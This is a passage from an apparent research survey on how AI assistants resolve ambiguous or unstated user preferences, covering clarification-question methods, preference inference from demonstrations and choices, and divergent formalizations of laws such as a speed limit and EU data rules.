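If the same action is best under every guess, no simulated answer can change the decision, so the assistant acts.

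In tests where an assistant planned household tasks for users simulated by a language model, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also satisfied about six percentage points more than an assistant that always asked.

Asking first is less useful if the user can easily correct a mistake. In a version of a question-answering test where users could correct answers, REVOIR often calculated that asking had no benefit over answering and waiting for a correction. Similarly, the shop's software could draft an email to a customer without asking first if the owner reads it before it goes out. A refund that the shop has already paid would be harder to get back.

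The calculation covers only the readings that the model generates. If none of its guesses about the refund clause mentions courier damage, every simulated answer will lead to the same decision about the cracked lamp. The estimated value of asking will then be close to zero, however serious the mistake would be.

### When the right reading isn't on the list

REVOIR builds on assistance games, which model a person and a machine that share a goal only the person knows at first. Earlier versions usually assume that this goal is fixed and comes from a known set. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduces open-universe assistance games, which drop both assumptions. The machine tracks a set of goals, written in ordinary language, that can change during the conversation. In the paper's example, a shopper first asks for cake ingredients,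 then settles on a vanilla cake for 12, and adds "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question.

The program GOOD proposes new sets of goals after each exchange and removes unlikely ones. In one version, a language model compares the remaining sets in pairs to judge which is more likely given the conversation. A set with α wins and β losses has an estimated win rate of α / (α + β). GOOD acts on sets with a high and reasonably certain win rate, and can ask more about the others. In shopping, household-robot and coding tasks, at least one version matched or beat an agent that only read the whole conversation, at a slightly higher cost. Language models played the users in these tests and did most of the grading.

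The reward in this framework is the number of current goals the machine satisfies. That count is too coarse for the refund clause, because an owner who wants both to keep loyal customers and to avoid losses on opened toasters has to say how much of one to give up for the other. Ma, Qu and colleagues say the framework extends to richer descriptions of what people want.

In a small experiment in the same paper, pairwise comparison picked the right answer to all 30 multiple-choice questions when the list of candidates included it. When a model had to write the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as for simpler methods. So ranking possible readings of a text may be much easier than coming up with the one its author had in mind.

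Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Is a Clarification?* that ambiguity depends partly on the model reading the text. Their example is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. If a model has information about only the 2016 film, Johansson is the only answer it can give, so the question isn't ambiguous for that model.

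They call the full set of valid answers the world's support, W, and the subset that a particular model can produce the model's support, M. Their rule for what the model should do depends only on M:

- If M is empty, abstain.
- If M contains one answer, give it.
- If M contains several, ask which the user meant.

Their method, CircleClar, estimates M by having the model list every plausible answer and write a more specific question for each, such as one that names the 1967 film. The model then answers each specific question several times, and CircleClar keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. The method was generally better than existing ones at detecting when a question was ambiguous for a given model and at choosing among the three responses.

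Larger models could generally produce more of the valid answers, though even the strongest missed many of them. An owner who replaces the shop's model with a larger one may therefore start getting questions about a clause that never prompted any before, even though the clause is as clear as it was.

The rule is less satisfactory for users. If someone means the 1967 film and the model recognises only the later one, they get the wrong actor and no warning. Tang, Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that M leaves out readings that a model recognises but can't answer. A model that recognises both films but can give the cast of only one ought to say so, but under their rule it simply answers. Similarly, a model that reads "return" only as "send back" would never ask who pays for damage on the way.

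### Letting the model run the interview

Instead of waiting for a doubtful case, a system can question the author in advance. Li, Tamkin and colleagues, in their study of how language models can elicit preferences, call this generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 questioned participants for five minutes, using open questions, yes-or-no questions or edge cases for them to judge. Other participants wrote a prompt describing their preferences, and in one task some labelled examples instead. GPT-4 then used each person's answers, prompt or labels to predict how that person would judge new cases. The study had 388 participants and three tasks:

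| Task | What GPT-4 predicted | New cases | Open questions compared with the other approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content recommendation | Whether the person would read an article | 16 | Significantly better |
| Moral reasoning | Whether the person would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread | 28 | About the same |
| Email validation | Whether the person would accept an address as well formed | 54 | Significantly better |

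The score rewarded methods that learned quickly as well as accurately. By the end of the five minutes, the questioned groups were generally still ahead, but not always by a statistically significant margin. So part of the advantage of questioning was speed, and after a point more questions added little.

People overestimated how much their prompts covered. In the article task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. In the email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one ending in .edu. The shop owner may likewise be satisfied with two sentences about refunds until the case of the opened toaster comes up.

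### Turning answers into rules

GATE keeps the answers as a transcript, which a model has to reinterpret for every decision. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, turn them into a short list of rules instead. Their system, CLIPR, has four steps:

1. A model reads about ten sample requests with several possible actions for each, but no correct answers. It looks for features that distinguish the actions, such as whether a drink is hot or cold.
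2. It asks the user about features that the conversation hasn't settled, with a limit of ten questions in the main tests.
3. It writes rules from the answers, for example "Always serve drinks cold."
4. It applies the rules while the user accepts or corrects its decisions. If accuracy drops unusually far, it can ask another question and revise a rule. It keeps the revision only if accuracy on the decisions it has already made doesn't fall.

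In the main tests, agents received requests that several actions would satisfy, but only one of those actions matched the user's preferences. The figures are averages over four language models.

| Test | CLIPR | GATE | No information about preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks | 83.3% | 64.0% | 50.3% |
| Tidying a house | 47.8% | 33.8% | 28.0% |
| Fetching objects | 67.1% | 60.3% | 30.8% |

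The researchers invented the preferences for these tests, and a language model played the user. CLIPR could also learn from corrections, which GATE doesn't use, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. In a separate study with 30 people, CLIPR chose correctly in 84.0% of familiar kitchen situations and GATE in 69.5%. In unfamiliar situations the two were close, at 87.3% and 85.3%.

A shop owner can read the rules and correct a mistake before it affects a customer. In Hyk and Saisubramanian's tests, rules written by one model often worked in another, sometimes better than the second model's own rules. The shop could therefore keep its rules when a provider retires a model, although it would still need to test them.

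CLIPR assumes that preferences stay the same, and its check on revisions only partly protects it from bad answers. When a simulated user deliberately contradicted its own preferences, CLIPR accepted 8 of 33 proposed changes to the rules.

### Asking before any code exists

An author can answer questions about a program before a model writes it. Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, built a tool that asks such questions for particle physics. It picks out at most three phrases in the instruction whose reading could change the program. For each phrase, it explains the problem, asks a question and offers two readings, each with a matching rewritten instruction. One is the more conventional reading, if there is one, and the other is a plausible alternative.

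In one example, the instructions told the program to discard any collision that produced a certain type of particle jet. One model's code looked for this type only among jets that met limits on momentum and angle, while another's looked among all jets. The instructions didn't specify which jets to search. Both programs could run, so a physicist who checked only for crashes would not have found the difference.

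Limiting the report to three phrases keeps the work manageable. Experts also give the tool a list of known trouble spots, which can include details that instructions in their field often leave out, such as when to record a measurement.

Both of the readings a system offers can be wrong, so its question should allow for a different answer. Hammad and Nojiri call their tool the Golden Axe Oracle, after Aesop's fable in which a goddess asks a woodcutter whether he has lost a golden axe or a silver one, when he has lost an ordinary one. An owner choosing between 14 and 30 days might likewise want 14 days for most of the year and longer after Christmas.

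### Do agents ask when they should?

Agents often don't ask, as Huang and colleagues found with computer tasks. This isn't always because they fail to detect the problem. Su and Cardie (2026), whose work Tang, Tomov and colleagues describe, found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to, but otherwise usually just answer it. More reasoning doesn't seem to fix this, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

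When agents do ask, they are not very good at choosing what to ask about. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this in November with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers and staff. An agent received a request and incomplete records, while an "operator" held the missing facts. For each fact, a program calculated

Δ = minₓ max(loss of plan x without the fact, loss of plan x with it)

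This is the worst loss that the safest plan risks if the agent doesn't know whether the fact is true. Unlike the value of information, it requires no probabilities. It is zero when the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true, as with the kettle on day 3.

The researchers paired facts that affected the best plan with similar-sounding facts that didn't. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changed the best route, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline had no effect on it. A fact can also matter a lot to the user without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cut the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but didn't change the best blend.

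The four models tested could usually make a workable plan when they had all the facts from the start, with only 5–28% of their initial plans impossible to carry out. That figure rose to 58–98% when they had to ask for the facts. Their questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar facts that didn't, so they were only slightly better targeted than questions asked without regard to which facts mattered.

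This test is harder than an ordinary conversation because the operator answered only questions about specific objects. "Any other constraints?" got no useful reply, though a real dispatcher might well respond by mentioning the 10:00 deadline. The results therefore measure how well agents target their questions, not how often they would fail with a cooperative person.

Agents recovered well after a rejection. In sessions with 19 human operators, 32.9% of one model's initial plans were impossible to carry out, but only 7.6% of its final plans were. A test that scored only the final plan would miss most of the poor questioning. Relying on a rejection to fix a plan may be acceptable for a delivery route that somebody checks in advance, but not for a refund that goes out immediately.

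The human sessions also cast some doubt on tests with simulated users. In 43% of their replies to an incorrect plan, people failed to mention the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated operator. The main results for REVOIR, GOOD and CLIPR all come from tests with simulated users, so these methods may need more questions, or do worse, with real ones.

### What people can and can't answer

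The calculation for day 20 assumed that the owner answers truthfully. If the answer is right only 80% of the time, perhaps because the owner is busy or misunderstands the question, its value falls from 12 to 6. At 60%, its value is zero, because the software can do no better than to refuse, whatever the owner says.

The wording of a question may also influence the answer, as it did with Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets. Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for this by comparing people whom GPT-4 had questioned with people who had only written a prompt. The two groups gave similar proportions of "yes" answers to each test case, so the questioning didn't seem to shift preferences overall. But shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out, and they didn't try leading questions. An assistant that asks the owner "Should we protect the shop from late returns?" might get a different deadline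 from one that asks "How long should customers have to change their minds?"

Users also get tired of questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tried a smaller model, Mixtral, which learned that one participant liked post-apocalyptic fiction and kept asking about it. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, after more than ten turns, Mixtral asked whether running could help build resilience for emergencies.

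Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, limited agents to 20 questions in CoShop, their test of shopping assistants, because earlier research suggests that users drop out if asked too many. They found that GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something the user had already said. For one film request, it asked over successive turns how strict each preference was. Such questions are reasonable because the answers show what the user would give up, but not if the user has to go through every preference before seeing any films.

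Their main concern is users who don't yet have the preference that the agent asks about. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots can't say how deep the tread should be without knowing why it matters. Saracay and colleagues divide the features of a product into three kinds, according to what a person needs before forming a preference:

- For a "search" feature, such as price, a question is enough.
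- For an "experience" feature, the person has to see examples.
- For a "credence" feature, such as the choice between two technical fabrics, the person needs an explanation.

People differ in which features fall into which group. In a study of 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

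CoShop simulates shoppers who start with only a few preferences and form others when the agent gives the right kind of help. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, then recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences formed so far, and the pair succeeds if that is the item a real customer bought or rated highly. The five models tested did best on clothes, where GPT-5.2 succeeded 56% of the time. The top success rates for films and books were 46% and 20%, both from GPT-4.1-mini.

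Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it had the shopper's full preferences at the start and 27.6% when it had to draw them out, so searching the catalogue wasn't the main problem. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions alone could reveal every preference, but 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. None of the models offered technical explanations unprompted. When the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of items with complete ones, GPT-4.1-mini's average rose from 36% to 46%. Newer, stronger models are now available and may do better.

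CoShop assumes that each shopper already has a right answer and that suitable help always leads to it, so it can't penalise an agent for talking someone into a preference. A shop owner who has never thought about courier damage may have no existing answer to "Who should bear the risk in transit?" The software could instead describe two cracked lamps, one with a courier's photo of a crushed box and one with no evidence, and ask what the owner would do about each. The owner could probably answer that, but the answers might change if the software described the lamps in the opposite order.

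## What can behaviour, examples and surrounding text reveal about unstated preferences?

A shop owner who can't say who should bear the risk of courier damage may have been deciding such cases for years. Software can learn from those decisions without asking the owner anything. It can also learn from drafts the owner corrected, the staff handbook, and the way someone arranged the shelves, although each kind of evidence misses different things.

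### Learning from demonstrations

*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well current models learn preferences by observation. Its benchmark covers 290 preferences in simulated homes, offices and shops. Some concern how to handle or store things, such as keeping eggs in the fridge, and others concern order, such as cleaning a surface before putting anything on it. A model received three unlabelled recordings of someone's past behaviour, then a vague instruction such as "Prepare an apple" in a new room. The recordings showed several habits at once, so the model also had to work out which one mattered.

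The researchers compared three conditions. They scored each plan by how many steps somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to make it correct, so lower is better. These are the results for GPT-5.5, which received the recordings as text logs:

| Condition | Handling and storage | Order of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan directly from the recordings | 6.07 | 21.92 |
| State the inferred preference, then plan | 2.41 | 12.48 |
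| Plan from the correct preference | 0.14 | 9.77 |

Correct plans averaged about 16 steps in the first column and 36 in the second. For handling and storage, GPT-5.5 made almost no errors once it had the correct preference, so the difficulty was in inferring that preference. Xu and colleagues draw this conclusion in general, but it fits the second column less well, because nearly half of the error there remained even when the model had the correct preference.

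Models clearly did better when they stated the preference before writing the plan. Much of the benefit came from thinking about the preference at all, since they also did much better when told to infer it silently and output only the plan. Writing it down added a smaller but consistent gain.

The recordings helped most where common sense was little guide. GPT-5.5 named the right handling or storage preference 92.5% of the time with the recordings and 82.0% without them. For ordering preferences, it was right 78.0% of the time with the recordings and 18.7% without them. Likewise, a model should learn little from past refunds about smashed lamps, which every shop treats alike, and much more about this owner's habits.

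A preference in words should also carry over to new places, because "wash fruit before cutting it" leaves out the details of the kitchen. The results in the table come from new rooms, so words did help there. In the paper's more direct comparison, moving to a new room reduced accuracy on ordering preferences from 86.9% to 78.0% for GPT-5.5, which read text logs, and from 68.2% to 52.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which watched video. This is weaker evidence because both models put the preference into words, so they differed in whether they used text logs or video.

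### From choices back to written rules

A shop is more likely to have a record of choices than videos of its owner at work. Constitutional AI uses written principles to judge which of two answers is better. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this backwards, starting with the judgments and recovering principles that would explain them:

1. A language model reads each pair of answers, sees which one somebody preferred, and proposes reasons, such as "select the more polite output".
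2. The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs. The program counts how often it picks the preferred answer, picks the other one, or doesn't apply.
4. The program discards principles that don't help, along with any that apply to less than 10% of the pairs, and keeps the best of the rest.

The researchers reversed a set of human judgments to check that the principles came from the data and not from the model's own preferences. Principles derived from 65 reversed pairs raised GPT-4o's agreement with other reversed judgments from 27% to 66%.

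Findeis and colleagues call the result a "lossy" and non-unique compression of the judgments. For example, if one return in a thousand involves a dispute about courier damage, the 10% threshold in step 4 would remove any principle about it, however consistently the owner had decided those cases. An owner is also likely to have left rare cases like these out of the written clause.

*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) adapts this method to turn a brief instruction and about 20 pairs into a prompt of 150 to 300 words. The paper compares this prompt with direct preference optimization (DPO), which used 1,000 pairs to adjust a model's weights. Across seven datasets, including mathematics, computer security and psychotherapy, a judge model preferred the answers from the prompt to those from DPO 75% of the time on average.

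That figure probably overstates how well the method works. The two approaches did about equally well against the original model with no specification or extra training, winning 70% and 71% of comparisons. The judge was also fairly weak, picking the known better answer in only 60% to 70% of the pairs used to check it. In a more direct test on five datasets, a judge counted how many of the inferred principles each of two new answers satisfied, and predicted that people would prefer the answer that satisfied more. It was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% without the principles. Most of the gain came from the security dataset, and accuracy fell on two others.

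The method performed poorly on a dataset of miscellaneous everyday requests, where the specification beat the original model only 55% of the time, compared with 70% for DPO. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that the method requires preferences that a few principles can capture. If the shop's 20 refunds came from two owners who disagree about opened boxes, no short list of rules would describe both owners' decisions. Any bias in the 20 decisions would also become part of the written policy.

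### Splitting a preference into parts

A rule inferred from one case is often only partly right, so *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) tests each part separately. Its program writes a summary or email using the preferences it has inferred so far, compares the result with the user's own version, and revises its list of preferences to explain the difference, up to three times per example. It then splits compound preferences, so that one about describing events as possibilities and adding emojis becomes two.

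Finally, it checks each part against the user's other texts. A model scores each text from −2 (strongly contradicts the preference) to +2 (strongly confirms it). The program drops any part that averages below 0.25 over at least two texts.

Suppose the shop's software infers from one case that the owner gives ten-year customers a full refund and a voucher. It then scores each part of this inference against three other cases. The refund scores +2, +1 and +2 (average 1.67), and the voucher scores −1, −2 and −1 (average −1.33), so the software keeps the refund and drops the voucher. If it had scored the two together, it might have discarded both because of the voucher.

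Splitting did not clearly improve how well the writing matched users' preferences, but scores varied less than half as much between runs. On a scale from −2 to +2, summaries scored 0.78 with split preferences and 0.81 with unsplit ones, and emails scored 1.10 and 1.09. GPT-4o simulated the users, so the results might differ with real people.

Showing the model a user's earlier texts worked as well for emails and better for summaries, where it scored 1.07. Some preferences, such as the layout of a screenplay, are easier to copy than to describe. Using both the examples and the inferred preferences gave the best scores, 1.32 and 1.64. This suggests the shop should keep its past refunds available to the software even after deriving rules from them.

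### Edits and rulings

An owner's correction to a draft shows the software both what they rejected and what they wanted. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that organises seminars by email and learns from two kinds of correction.

The first is a ruling on a case that no existing policy covers. In their example, a professor asks to speak over Zoom. The assistant asks the organiser, who replies "Zoom is allowed." It then answers the professor and adds a policy that allows Zoom for anyone who requests it. In a test on 100 messages, GPT-4o judged whether the existing policies covered each one. It was correct 93% of the time when it could see the policies and some worked examples, and 79% of the time with neither.

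The new policy may be broader than the organiser meant. The organiser might make an exception for a sought-after professor but still expect a doctoral student to come in person. The assistant would apply the policy to the student without asking again.

DoubleAgents is more careful with edits. It summarises each change in a sentence, such as that the organiser removed two people from an invitation list, and is instructed not to infer motives. The organiser might have removed them because they were too senior, or because they had already replied. Recording only the change leaves both explanations open, but the assistant still has to interpret the change when planning the next round of invitations.

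### Rules written somewhere else

Some preferences that seem unstated are written in a document that accompanies the request. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, studied 1,899 tasks that pair a short request with a long manual, policy or dataset. In one, the user asks for a log of anomalies in a stream of events. The accompanying text requires an exact warning label whenever a reserved event number is missing, so an answer that finds the missing number but omits the label is wrong.

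Some of the grading criteria concerned local rules of this kind rather than facts. The researchers could trace 95.5% of these criteria to the task or its accompanying text, but only 23.3% could be inferred from the request alone.

This is encouraging, but it mostly isn't evidence that models can infer unstated preferences, because the text stated 71.6% of the criteria outright and gave another 21.1% as validation requirements. Only 2.8% had to come from examples or repeated conventions. The benchmark's experts presumably also wrote each task so that its text would determine the answer, whereas nobody has checked whether the shop's handbook covers courier damage. Searching the handbook should still come before guessing or interrupting the owner.

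Finding the rules is also easier than following them. When Zhong and colleagues had a model list its obligations before answering, the lists covered 94.4% of the criteria about local rules. Adding this list, along with a check and a repair step, raised the share of tasks GPT-5.1 got completely right from 22.6% to only 28.1%.

### The vase that nobody broke

The state of a room can also reveal its owner's preferences. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine that Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot should go around it.

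Formally, the robot considers different rewards θ that Alice might have. For each one it adds up the probabilities of all the histories τ that would have led to the room's present state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

Suppose Alice has crossed the room 20 times without breaking the vase. If she were indifferent to it, each crossing would have a 10% chance of breaking it, and the vase would survive all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰ = 0.12. If she cared, the chance per crossing would be 1%, and the vase would survive with probability 0.99²⁰ = 0.82. Starting from even odds, the robot should now be 87% sure that she cares. The numbers are invented, but they show how evidence that she cares builds up with each safe crossing.

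A robot could also protect the vase by not changing anything its instructions leave out, but it would then avoid changes that Alice wants. In another test, a toy train needed a new battery to keep running. The robot that inferred preferences from the room replaced the battery, while robots that penalised change let the train stop when their instructions didn't mention the train. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) later treated the state of a room as one of many kinds of implicit human choice.

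A shelf of discounted toasters in opened boxes similarly suggests that the shop's owner has been accepting opened returns. But Shah and colleagues tested their method in small simulated worlds, where the robot had an exact model of how the world worked and a hand-written list of features to consider. Software in a real shop would have to find out how the toasters got onto the shelf, since the supplier might have sent them in opened boxes.

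### Where behaviour runs out

The same battery test shows that one piece of behaviour can have several explanations. A battery was missing and the train was running, so Alice might have wanted the train to run or might have disliked having batteries around. The robot couldn't tell which, but this happened not to matter because both preferences led it to put a battery in the train. The ambiguity did matter in the cheese experiment, where one set of conversations fitted two different values.

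Behaviour also can't reveal preferences about situations that never arose. When the researchers moved the vase away from Alice's usual route, its being unbroken was no longer evidence that she wanted it intact, and the robot broke it. Similarly, if a shop has never received a cracked lamp, there are no past refunds for cracked lamps to learn from.

People also act against their own preferences. An owner might refuse a refund because the customer was rude, or approve one just to close on time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that systems that learn rewards from people also pick up their biases, beliefs and temporary states along with their preferences. More data will average out the effect of an occasional bad mood, but not the effect of a habit the owner regrets.

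*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that software can't infer an owner's preferences from a record of refunds by choosing the simplest explanation. An owner who always does what best serves a goal makes exactly the same choices as one who always does what worst serves the opposite goal. We dismiss the second explanation because we already have views about how people go wrong, and the record of refunds doesn't contain those views.

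Finally, some rules leave no trace in the finished work. In *ZORO*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents two kinds of written rules. Coding rules govern the program itself, such as how to name things. Process rules govern what the agent does while writing it. One such rule is to ask the user before introducing a new colour, and the finished program looks the same whether or not the agent asked.

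With the rules in an ordinary instruction file, agents followed 59% of the coding rules and 35% of the process rules. When ZORO attached rules to steps of the plan and required proof of compliance, the figures rose to 75% and 87%. The researchers explain the original gap by suggesting that agents can pick up coding rules from existing code but not process rules. This is plausible, but they gave agents the rules, so they didn't test whether agents could infer them. They also used only nine tasks, and the uncertainty ranges for 59% and 35% overlap.

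The shop's accounts have the same limitation. They show a £200 refund but not whether a manager approved it first. A log of each step would show whether one did, just as the logs in *Inferring the Unspoken* let GPT-5.5 recover most ordering preferences. A business that wants software to learn its procedures therefore needs to record the steps as well as the outcomes.

### When to show the author an inferred preference

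An owner can't reasonably approve every inference, and a wrong guess about the date format in an email does very little harm. The owner's approval is worth seeking when the answer could change what the software does and a mistake would be serious. This is more often true of a rule than of a single decision, because a rule affects every later case.

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to limit the questions an assistant asks. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to a museum, expecting to cross the river and pass through the city centre. The tourist wants to see the centre but doesn't say so, because every route they know goes through it. An assistant that knows about the metro could choose a route that skips the centre. The method lists the places the tourist might consider unavoidable and looks for a route that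 includes them all. If it finds one, it doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise it asks first about the places it can't reach, since no route can include those. The method assumes the tourist answers correctly.

In a ten-person study of DoubleAgents, people's comfort with letting the assistant draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8 out of 7 over two days. Their comfort with letting it also send them rose from about 3 to 4.3, but this barely changed for emails asking someone to clarify a reply. The organisers who used it for real events kept the right to approve every action. The ratings don't show whether the assistant had learned the right policies.

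An inferred rule is easier to judge alongside the case it came from. In a scenario that Ma, Wang and colleagues describe, a developer confirms that new folder icons should be green, and ZORO proposes a rule that all new icons should be green. The developer can accept, edit or reject the rule, and seeing the original decision makes it easier to notice that the rule covers more than folders. In their study with 12 programmers, users revised 13 rules that agents had misapplied in a first task, and agents applied 12 of them correctly in the second. The study had no comparison group with unrevised rules, so some of the improvement may have come from the change of task.

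Approving a rule doesn't guarantee that the software will follow it, and Krishnan and colleagues warn that people may treat a readable rule as a guarantee. Inferring preferences can also invade someone's privacy, so Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say that systems should do it only with explicit consent. The shop's software would therefore need the owner's permission before it studies past decisions, as well as approval for any rule it proposes.

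## How much does ambiguity in the text change what the system does?

Two careful people could turn the refund clause into different programs without either making a mistake. Researchers have measured how much such readings differ for a traffic law, EU legislation, programming tasks and a model specification. The differences can be very large, but readers also disagree about clear texts, so ambiguous wording explains only part of each difference.

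### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit looks like the easiest law to automate, because a car is either over it or not. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in a 2013 paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, by asking 52 programmers to write software that would find violations in a driving record and issue mock tickets. The record came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute, and the researchers supplied a matching file of speed limits. Everyone worked alone on the same data.

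Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and quotes from their instructions, which required one group to implement "the letter of the law". Another group received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy, and a spoken briefing on it. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the alternative to the letter of the law was its intent, which would mean tolerating minor infractions.

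Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. To see how, suppose a car records its speed once a second and goes over the limit three times, for 20, 100 and 180 seconds, never by more than 4 mph.

| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One per reading above the limit | 300 |
| One per unbroken stretch above the limit | 3 |
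| One per stretch of at least a minute | 2 |
| One per stretch, ignoring anything under 5 mph over | 0 |

All four programs use the same figures for the car's speed and the speed limit. They differ in what they count as one offence, whether its duration matters and how much tolerance they allow. The law didn't have to settle what counts as one offence while officers used speed guns, because officers don't collect continuous readings. The rule is mostly underspecified rather than ambiguous, as this report uses those terms.

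Tolerance is a different matter because practice departs from the text. Police usually let drivers go 5 to 10 mph over the limit, according to Ars Technica. Some tolerance also seems fair, since hills pushed the test car over the limit even when its cruise control was set exactly to the limit. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that perfect enforcement is dangerous partly because lawmakers wrote many laws assuming, without saying so, that officers would show leniency and discretion. If so, a program that tickets every violation follows the text but overrides a preference the lawmakers left unstated. The same article mentions that red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, so someone has already had to choose a number for leniency there.

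Robohub reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The other said she would if she could add a back door for herself.

The experiment shows that programmers can turn a short, numerical rule into very different systems. It can't show how often this happens, because it used one rule and one commute. The student programmers had no legal training, so some of the spread may come from mistakes that a traffic lawyer would have caught. The reports also don't break down the tickets by group, which would be the most informative comparison because it would show how much of the spread remained when programmers had a detailed specification.

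Choices like these can also go unnoticed once software is in use. Harry Surden, who moderated the conference panel where Hartzog and Conti presented the paper, gave the example of TurboTax, a program that prepares American tax returns. It contains many judgments about what tax law means, and the Internal Revenue Service has more or less accepted them without question.

### Finding the exact cases where two readings differ

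*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, by Julius Vernie and Matthias Grabmair, presents a way to list the situations in which programs disagree, whereas a count of tickets shows only that they do. In the paper, nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each turned the same ten provisions of EU law into logic.

The method is easiest to follow on the paper's own invented example, a rule about keeping personal data. An organisation may keep the data if it has a legal basis for doing so and no ground for deletion applies. It must delete the data if

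- (a) the retention period has expired;
- (b) the person has requested erasure.

The rule has no "and" or "or" between (a) and (b). Let b mean that there is a legal basis, p that the period has expired and e that the person has requested erasure. One reader takes either condition as enough for deletion, and another requires both. Their rules for when the organisation may keep the data are

f₁ = b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e)

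f₂ = b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". If there is no legal basis, neither rule allows the organisation to keep the data. If there is one, the results are:

| Period expired? | Erasure requested? | Either is enough | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Keep | Keep |
| Yes | No | **Delete** | **Keep** |
| No | Yes | **Delete** | **Keep** |
| Yes | Yes | Delete | Delete |

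The readings differ exactly when there is a legal basis and one of the two conditions holds without the other. With three conditions, anyone can find this by hand. With 30, a truth table would have more than a billion rows, so Vernie and Grabmair use a solver to search for the shortest combinations of facts that guarantee a disagreement. A language model then turns some of these combinations into stories that a lawyer can judge. In the example, the lawyer would judge whether a hospital may keep a patient's records when the retention period expired last month and the patient hasn't asked for erasure.

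Real formalizations must be matched before the solver can compare them, because two models rarely divide a law into the same parts. One might treat "erasure requested" as a single fact, while another splits it into separate request channels. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the parts that meant the same thing. The solver then compared each pair of formalizations at the most detailed level they shared and ignored anything below it. In the example, the comparison covers all five parts of the first formalization and five of the seven in the second. Vernie and Grabmair combine these shares into a coverage score, here √(1 × 5/7) = 0.85.

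### Half the pairs disagree

Nine models each formalized ten provisions, giving 360 pairs of formalizations. The researchers set aside pairs with coverage below 0.4, which nearly always agreed because there was little to compare. Of the remaining 304 pairs, about half disagreed on at least one possible case. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of disagreements was only 0.09, so a reviewer can't assume that two formalizations with similar structures will decide cases the same way.

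Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the other model in 71% of its pairs, and Qwen 3.5 did so in 32%. These rates don't measure quality, since a model can disagree with the others because it is right. Each model's rate also varied by at least 50 percentage points across provisions.

Some pairs had a single pattern of disagreement, and one had 58,283. The solver counts every logically possible combination of facts on which two readings disagree, however unlikely in practice. A single "or" in place of an "and" near the top of a long rule can produce thousands of these combinations. So the method shows where two readings disagree, but it doesn't estimate how many people would get a different decision.

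The effects of ambiguity are easier to see when the output can be counted. *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, Coppola's 2026 study of Italy's electoral law, found that the choice between two readings of the law changes which deputies are elected.

### Is the system banned or not?

One disagreement concerns the EU AI Act, which bans systems that sort people by their biometric data to infer their race. The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired biometric datasets", or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The grammar leaves open whether the data in the second phrase must also be lawfully acquired.

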